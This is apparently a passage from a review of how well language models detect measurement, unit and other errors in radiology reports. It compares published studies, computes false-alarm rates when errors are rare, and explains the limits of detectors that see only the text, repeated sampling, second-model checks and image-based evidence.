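Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) report much less favourable results in a later study, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*. They made four altered versions of each of 256 reports. Each version contained one error: a wrong location, a physiologically impossible or nonsensical finding, a diagnostic inconsistency, or an inappropriate recommendation. The models had to decide whether the report contained an error and, if so, which of the four types it was.

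The table shows the results for impossible findings.

| Type of report | GPT-4.1 flagged the report | GPT-4.1 also named the right type | Llama 3.3 flagged the report | Llama 3.3 also named the right type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 46.2% | 16.3% | 32.7% | 8.7% |
| MRI | 33.7% | 8.7% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| X-ray | 47.9% | 12.5% | 39.6% | 8.3% |

The study has no separate category for numbers. Its published example of an impossible finding changes "calcifications" in the brain to "metal calcifications", which involves no measurement. The 46% and 34% are therefore not detection rates for wrong values or units, and they don't contradict the 88%.

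The study's results bear on one of the five checks, recognising an impossible size. If a model often accepts metal calcifications, it might also accept a tube 43 cm above the carina, especially when the prompt doesn't mention measurements. A fixed upper limit on the distance would be a safer way to catch that mistake. The results have little bearing on the checks for repeated values and arithmetic, which require little knowledge of the body.

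Even as a measure of impossible findings, the results are hard to interpret. The researchers tested only altered reports, so they can't show how often GPT-4.1 flags a correct one, and a model that flagged every report would have scored 100%. When GPT-4.1 flagged a CT report with an impossible finding, it named the wrong type of error about two-thirds of the time, so it may sometimes have flagged the report for some other reason. But the researchers' statement that the models miss more than 90% of impossible findings is too harsh, because it counts a flagged report as a miss if the model chose the wrong type of error. A warning of the wrong type could still lead a radiologist to reread the report.

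### Newer models and real mistakes

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From zero-shot to fine-tuning*, scored numerical errors as a separate category, which covers missing or wrong units and implausible values in Chinese ultrasound reports. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the errors and most of its flags are right.

With instructions alone, GPT-o3 scored 0.73 for units and values and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.72. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini's score to 0.74. The best result, 0.88, came from Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on 1,050 annotated reports.

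The researchers planted those errors, but they also tested the models on 300 reports with mistakes that radiologists had made in routine work. Averaged over all six types of error, the trained Qwen3-14B fell from 0.74 on planted errors to 0.71 on real ones, while Gemini with examples rose from 0.73 to 0.78. Qwen3-14B may have partly learned from its training how the researchers plant errors. Another limit is that the category covers only *implausible* values, so changing 4.9 cm to 5.8 cm wouldn't qualify.

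The strongest results on real mistakes come from Wang and colleagues, who tested models on their Kunming reports, 4.6% of which contained errors. Another version of Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. It found nearly all the errors in the category that includes wrong units, but that category also covers misnumbered impressions and ambiguous punctuation, and the paper doesn't report a separate result for units.

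Wang and colleagues chose Qwen3 after comparing five models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 10,000 of the reports. Qwen3 was the most accurate, at 96%. However, if these reports had errors about as often as the full collection, always answering "no error" would have been right about 95% of the time, so the comparison gives little evidence of which model is best at finding mistakes.

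In the Kunming study, *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) deliberately excluded errors that only the image could reveal. They kept 1,363 of 4,480 reports that had a record of corrections. The excluded reports included misdiagnoses, disputed cases and reports in which someone would have to re-examine the image to confirm the error. DeepSeek-R1, the best of eight models, found 89% of the errors in the main test. This result is useful for proofreading, but it applies only to mistakes that a careful reader could confirm from the text. The study has no category for numerical errors.

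### False alarms when errors are rare

A hospital also needs to know what share of a detector's warnings point to real errors, which depends heavily on how common errors are. In *RadCLARE*, Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025) report wrong units in 117 of 571,264 finished reports, or about 0.02%.

Suppose a hospital checks 100,000 reports, 20 of which contain a wrong unit. Assume the detector finds 95% of these errors, as GPT-4o did with numerical errors in Salam and colleagues' test, and wrongly flags 1.25% of correct reports.

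- Wrong units found: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- Correct reports flagged: 0.0125 × 99,980 ≈ 1,250
- Share of flags that are right: 19 ÷ (19 + 1,250) ≈ 1.5%

A radiologist would have to read about 67 flagged reports to find one wrong unit. For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one correct report in 5,000. Salam and colleagues' 20 unchanged reports are far too few to show whether any model has an error rate that low.

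The 0.02% is itself uncertain. Pan and colleagues also had experts annotate 1,000 reports from the same collection, supposedly chosen at random, and these contained 40 wrong units. At a rate of 0.02%, 1,000 reports should contain 0.2. Either the sample was not typical or the count for the whole collection missed most of the errors. If 4% of reports really had a wrong unit, about 76% of the same detector's flags would be right. (Their own detector, RadCLARE, found 34 of the 40.)

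Kim, Lee and colleagues measured the problem on 1,000 real reports of four kinds, without planting any errors. When OpenAI's o3 read each report with a single prompt, it flagged about 190, and reviewers confirmed an error in only 12. The researchers then had a smaller model remove headers and other irrelevant text before o3 looked for errors and rechecked each one it found. This reduced the flags to 88, of which 14 (16%) were correct.

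That is far below the 90% in Kunming. One reason is that the Kunming reports contained more confirmed errors. Another is that Wang and colleagues counted misspellings and punctuation as errors, while Kim, Lee and colleagues counted a flag as a false alarm if it was for a typing mistake or a suspected error that the images couldn't confirm. The 16% is therefore a cautious estimate. Nobody checked the reports that o3 didn't flag, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

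### A ceiling for any text-only detector

Better models can reduce false alarms and find more contradictions, but they can't recover information that the text doesn't contain. Suppose a report mentions a tube's distance once and nothing else in it depends on that distance. A tester alters a random half of many such reports, changing 4.9 cm to 5.8 cm and vice versa. When a detector reads a report that gives 5.8 cm, the text doesn't show whether that is the original value.

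If the tester altered this report, the original distance must have been 4.9 cm. If not, it was 5.8 cm. The evidence that the report is altered is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(this text | altered) ÷ P(this text | unaltered)

The rest of the text is the same in both cases, so this simplifies to

LR = P(original value | rest of the text) ÷ P(stated value | rest of the text)

Here, "original value" means the value that the edit would have replaced. The tester altered half the reports, so the probability that this one is altered is LR ÷ (1 + LR).

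If 4.9 cm and 5.8 cm are equally likely given the rest of the text, LR is 1 and the probability is 50%. No detector can then beat chance. Each distance appears equally often in altered and unaltered reports, so a detector that flags 80% of the wrong distances will also flag 80% of the correct ones. The same limit applies to a radiologist who reads only the text.

The table shows this for three edits, using invented frequencies. The unit swap, like the value change, works in both directions.

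| Edit | Reports per 10,000 with the original value | Reports per 10,000 with the stated value | LR | Probability of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, 4.9 cm → 5.8 cm | 300 | 300 | 1 | 50% |
| Tube, 4.3 cm → 4.3 mm | 400 | 1 | 400 | 99.8% |
| Kidney cyst, 5 mm → 5 cm | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | 60% |

The second edit is easy to detect because very few tubes end 4.3 mm above the carina. The third is also a tenfold error, but simple kidney cysts can be a few millimetres or several centimetres wide, so neither size looks odd, and even the best possible detector would be right only 60% of the time. The difficulty of detecting a unit swap depends on the object being measured, so a test made up mostly of tubes would overstate how well detectors find wrong units.

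Other statements in the report change the ratio. A statement that the tube is in a satisfactory position makes 4.3 mm even less likely to be the true distance. With a recommendation to pull the tube back by 4 cm, 4.3 mm fits and 4.3 cm looks wrong. An original value left in the impression reveals the error for the same reason.

The 99.8% also depends on the tester having altered half the reports. If only 0.02% of units were wrong, then in 10,000 reports, an average of 400 × 0.0002 = 0.08 would give 4.3 mm for a tube at 4.3 cm, while one would correctly give 4.3 mm. A report of 4.3 mm would then be about 12 times as likely to be correct as to have the wrong unit. Someone should look at the X-ray in either case, because a tube that low needs to be moved.

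A model can beat the ceiling in a test without being any better at finding real errors if it has memorised the original reports or if the edits have a recognisable style. For example, if radiologists usually round tube distances to the nearest half centimetre and the editing software doesn't, a value like 5.8 cm will be more common in altered reports than in real ones. A detector trained on those edits could learn to flag unrounded numbers, which wouldn't help it find a radiologist's mistake.

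### Substitutes for a reference

When no reference is available, testers can compare a number with a plausible range, generate the report several times to see whether the number stays the same, or ask a second model. Each method can find some errors and miss others. For example, if a tube's true distance is 2.2 cm, which is too low, and a report generation model writes 4.3 cm, all three methods could miss the error.

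#### Plausible ranges

A check against the accepted range of 3 to 7 cm passes the incorrect value of 4.3 cm and would reject the correct value of 2.2 cm. A range based on normal positions flags the patients who most need attention, whether or not their measurements are correct.

A wider range, such as 0 to 12 cm, avoids this by accepting nearly every real tube measurement, and it would still reject 43 cm. But it would also accept 4.3 mm, so this check would miss the unit swap that matters most for a breathing tube. A range works best as a test for impossible values, with a separate warning for the reader to check the image when a value is unusual.

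#### Agreement across repeated samples

A model can write a different report each time it receives the same image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, used these differences to find unreliable sentences. They generated a report from a chest X-ray, then generated 10 more from the same image. Software extracted the medical terms from each sentence of the first report and looked for them in the others:

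uncertainty = 1 − average share of the sentence's terms that appear in each of the other reports

If every term appears in all 10 reports, the uncertainty is 0. If none appears in any of them, it is 1.

In reports generated by RaDialog, an older model, the most uncertain sentence was also the least accurate in 82.9% of cases, but the most certain sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1%. The researchers attribute this gap to hallucinations that the model repeats confidently. They judged accuracy by comparing terms with those in the radiologist's report and didn't test measurements separately.

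For numbers, a tester could look at the spread of the sampled distances. If 10 reports put the same tube anywhere from 1.8 to 7.2 cm above the carina, the model clearly isn't measuring it reliably. But a model that falls back on a typical distance might give 10 answers between 4.1 and 4.5 cm for the tube at 2.2 cm, all of them about 2 cm too high. A narrow spread is therefore only weak evidence that a number is right.

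Sampling has the same weakness when a model summarises text, because a model that copies accurately will repeat a mistake in the findings every time.

#### A second model's opinion

A second model helps most when it makes different errors from the first. Models trained on similar reports may make the same errors, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. For example, MAIRA-2 and Med-Gemini both gave 4.5 cm for the same tube without any information about the image's scale. In the invented case, a second model that also tended to report typical distances would support the wrong value of 4.3 cm.

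Rechecking can still remove false alarms. When Kim, Lee and colleagues had o3 look for errors and recheck them in separate steps instead of one prompt, wrong flags fell from 151 to 74, while confirmed errors went from 13 to 14. But the recheck instructions accepted only contradictions or inaccuracies within the report. If the first step had correctly flagged a wrong distance that fitted the rest of the text, the second would have had to dismiss the flag.

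A model's output can also affect the answer key. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a junior radiologist marked the errors, models including DeepSeek-R1 suggested more, and a senior radiologist made the final decision. DeepSeek-R1 then came first in the test. Any error that it and both radiologists had missed would be absent from the key, so missing it again would not lower the model's score. The 89% may therefore be somewhat too high.

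#### Evidence from the image

The right information from the image can increase the accuracy a detector is able to reach. According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a prototype called ATARI was 97.4% accurate at checking reports for left-right errors when it used text alone, and 98.3% when it also used the image. The gain was small, perhaps because the text often states the side more than once. It could be larger for a distance that appears only once.

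*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) compares a language model that reads only the report with one that also receives scores for the visual evidence of each disease or abnormality. A score of 0.6 or more counts as strong evidence that the condition is present, and 0.2 or less as strong evidence that it is absent. The model is instructed to look for conditions that the report omits, mentions too hesitantly or wrongly affirms. The scores don't depend on how far a tube is from the carina, so they would be the same for 4.3 cm and 4.3 mm. To check that number, the model needs a distance measured on the image, such as the one CarinaNet+ supplies to FactCheXcker.
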